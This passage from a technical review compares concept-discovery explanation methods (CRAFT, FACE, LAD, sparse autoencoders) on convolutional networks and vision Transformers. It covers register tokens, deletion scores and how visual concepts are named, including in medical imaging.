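Results on other convolutional networks were similar, except on MobileNetV3, a small network, where recovery fell to 0.839 for CRAFT and 0.856 for FACE but stayed at 0.999 for LAD. Akash and colleagues suggest that fixed coefficients stabilise the decomposition when a network has little redundancy. MobileNetV3 also uses an activation function that can return slightly negative values, which NMF can't reproduce. But LAD's factors are non-negative too, so negative values can't be the whole explanation.

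*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) objects to all these methods on the grounds that a weighted sum of concepts can't capture the relationships in a convolutional network's activations, especially when classes look very similar. It replaces NMF with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each activation and rebuilds it with non-linear layers. It also points out that NMF starts from random values and can give different concepts each time. The first objection is less convincing than the second, because in the last layer the classifier itself only averages the activations and takes a weighted sum, so a linear decomposition matches the computation. With a non-linear reconstruction, the contributions of the concepts no longer add up to the score.

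### Vision Transformers

Like BERT, a vision Transformer has two-way attention, a classification head and often a classification token, the three properties that matter most for the text methods. A decoder has neither two-way attention nor a classification token, and when it is used through prompting, it has no classification head either. LACOAT should therefore need fewer changes for a vision Transformer than for Llama. The method could cluster patch tokens together with classification tokens and follow the most important ones from layer to layer. Vision Transformers, like the text models, have negative activations, so plain NMF won't work on them.

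CRAFT's data preparation carries over to vision Transformers because they can process crops too. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, used it on two ResNets and four vision Transformers, with ten concepts per class. To find out which concepts two networks share, they trained a sparse linear model to predict the coefficients of one network's concepts from the other network's activations, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients.

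Most concepts in the networks Kondapaneni and colleagues compared had a correlation above 0.6. A ResNet50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision Transformer seemed to lack, since predictions of it from the Transformer's activations were too high for gym equipment and too low for people. In a controlled test, they trained one network to associate a pink square with a species of duck and another to ignore the square. As expected, the second network's activations could hardly predict the first one's pink-square concept (a correlation of about 0). Some of the differences between real networks may come from how the concepts were extracted, because NMF-style reconstructions fit some networks better than others. Kondapaneni and colleagues see no obstacle to using the method on language models, where it could show which concepts BERT and Llama share.

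#### Removing concepts from the wrong tokens

Akash and colleagues overlook this work when they state that no existing concept-discovery method was designed for both convolutional networks and vision Transformers. They tried using LAD on both. In a ViT-B/16, they replaced the 196 patch tokens just before the last block with their reconstructions, then ran the last block and the head. On the same 500 ImageNet classes, recovery and insertion were both 0.98, but deletion was 0.02.

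The classification token explains most of this. It had already collected information about the image in earlier blocks, and the researchers left it unchanged. Suppose the token contributes 3 points to the lead of "elephant" over the next class, and the last block's attention to the patches adds 0.2. Removing every concept from the patches then lowers the lead only from 3.2 to 3. Akash and colleagues make this point about deletion, yet they take the high recovery as a sign that LAD reconstructs the patches well. The unchanged token could have preserved the predictions even if the reconstructions were poor. The reconstructions probably weren't perfect, because LAD's non-negative factors can't produce negative entries.

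Removing a concept from a decoder's final token can fail because a later block copies the concept back from other tokens. Here, by contrast, the researchers changed the other tokens, and the classification token, which determines the label, kept its information. A better test would remove each concept from the classification token right before the head, as text researchers do with BERT. A concept vector learned from patches may not fit that token, so the vectors would have to be learned from classification tokens as well. Redundancy between attention heads can also hide a concept's effect, which is why Kowal and colleagues removed many concepts at once in their video Transformers.

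LAD's heat maps located concepts less accurately on the Transformer than on convolutional networks, which deletion scores can't explain. On convolutional networks, the maps usually highlighted the part each concept was named after. On the Transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Concepts of colour and texture, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, were located more accurately. Attention mixes information from across the image, so a patch token near the end of the network may not describe its own patch. Goldberg and colleagues still detected objects well from the few strongest patches in CLIP, so the patches carry information about the objects even if its location is unreliable.

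#### Patches that store something else

Some patch tokens in vision Transformers have unusually long activation vectors. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that one of these tokens predicts the image's class much better than an ordinary patch token does, but contains less information about its own patch. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), which summarises these results, adds that a linear classifier is worse at predicting where in the image these tokens come from. In DINOv2, a vision Transformer trained without labels, the vectors of these tokens have lengths above 150, while all token vectors in its predecessor, DINO, have lengths below 100.

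These outliers tend to appear in uniform background, such as sky, where the model loses little by overwriting the local content. A heat map for "dog" might highlight a patch of sky because the model stores its summary of the image there, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background. The outliers can also distort clusters and reconstructions, as extreme values do in a decoder, but they are harder to exclude because their positions vary from image to image.

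The usual remedy is to add registers, extra input tokens that have no image content and that the model can use for such storage. The 2023 study trains models with registers and discards them at the model's output. Concept methods may need to keep them, since they may now hold information that affects the label.

Retraining isn't always necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and uses those neurons to move the large values to registers in an already trained model. Performance is comparable to that of trained registers. Strictly speaking, one still needs to check that the labels are preserved, because the explained model is no longer exactly the original one.

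It is less clear which models need this treatment, partly because of how researchers define an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. By that rule every model has outliers, even one whose tokens are all about the same length, so it matters whether those tokens also behave differently. Researchers are also still studying what registers encode, as *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) points out. Outliers probably aren't the main reason for LAD's poor heat maps, because outliers would produce isolated bright spots and those maps were diffuse.

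#### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

SAEs suit patch tokens better than NMF does, but they are as unstable here as in language models. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses the instability by keeping each concept vector close to a weighted average of real activations, a looser version of the constraint in convex NMF. On pictures of rabbits, the resulting features separated ears, face, body and paws more finely than an ordinary SAE did. This doesn't show that a classifier uses those parts, though it makes a good visual explanation. Models such as DINOv2 don't predict class labels until someone adds a classification head, so without one there is no way to test whether changing a feature changes the predicted label.

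### Giving a visual concept a name

ConSim found that a plain list of words can describe a text concept well. Image concepts have no such list, and the obvious substitute, a set of typical crops, is more open to interpretation. Four crops of a yellow taxi door could stand for taxis, doors, yellow or shiny metal. Ghorbani and colleagues measured this ambiguity by asking people to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

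A model that handles both images and text can write the description. Kondapaneni and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o two collages for the barbell concept. The first contained typical crops, and the second contained crops where the other network's prediction was too high. ChatGPT-4o described the first as people lifting weights and the second as mostly equipment, which was close to the researchers' own conclusion. This works with any extraction method, but because the description is based only on the pictures, it can miss what the network responds to.

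LAD chooses the concept names first, which keeps them consistent between images. "Maple neck" marked the neck of an electric guitar in every example, while FACE's leading concept moved from one part to another. However, LAD can only find concepts that GPT-4o-mini associates with the class. GPT-4o-mini might well propose "player dribbling" for basketball, but not a photographer's logo that happens to appear in the training pictures. In this respect LAD is closer to TCAV than to ACE, but a language model picks the concepts instead of a person.

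A method can also attach a concept name to the wrong part of an image. On retina photographs, LAD had a deletion score of 0.954, compared with 0.863 for FACE. On skin lesions it still beat the other methods, but scored only 0.418. Most of its concepts there marked the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin rather than the interior, whose texture matters for the diagnosis. A reader could easily trust such an explanation too much, because "irregular shape" at the edge of a mole sounds like something a dermatologist would say.

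Researchers reproduced the main results of Mammo-CLIP Dissect, a framework that labels parts of a network with terms from a list of mammography concepts. They again found that clinically meaningful concepts emerged over the layers of Mammo-CLIP, an image-text model. They then applied the framework to their own ResNet101 classifier, trained on images alone. Its activations matched the clinical terms less well than Mammo-CLIP's did, and more of its concepts were unrelated to mammography.

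The researchers suggest that training on images alone may make explanations less useful to clinicians. That is plausible, since training on radiology reports may lead a model to represent the ideas that radiologists write about. But the two models differ in more than whether they were trained on text, and a framework built around Mammo-CLIP may identify Mammo-CLIP's own concepts more easily. The researchers also didn't measure the models' performance on the images used for the comparison, so the ResNet101 could be relying on useful patterns that have no clinical name, or it could be a weaker classifier.

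### Which text methods have researchers run on images?

Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on both photographs of animals and film reviews. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, describes it as a direct successor of ACE with extra training objectives. HI-Concept was designed for language models, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on text. Le Bail and colleagues call ClassifSAE's performance on other kinds of data an open question.

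HI-Concept and ClassifSAE don't mathematically require text. Both need one activation per input and the classifier's output. In an image network, the activation can be the pooled activation or the classification token. The number of classes is a bigger obstacle. The text experiments had at most a handful of classes and typically about 20 concepts, while LAD learned 25 concepts for each of 500 ImageNet classes, or 12,500 in total. HI-Concept failed on the news task with far fewer concepts.

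ACE, CRAFT and LAD avoid this by treating each class separately. ClassifSAE can't, because it learns which features predict the label, and all examples in a single class have the same label. A medical classifier would be a better first test than ImageNet. The retinal network explained with LAD has only five classes, close to the four in the news task, and its deletion scores would provide a baseline for ClassifSAE and HI-Concept.
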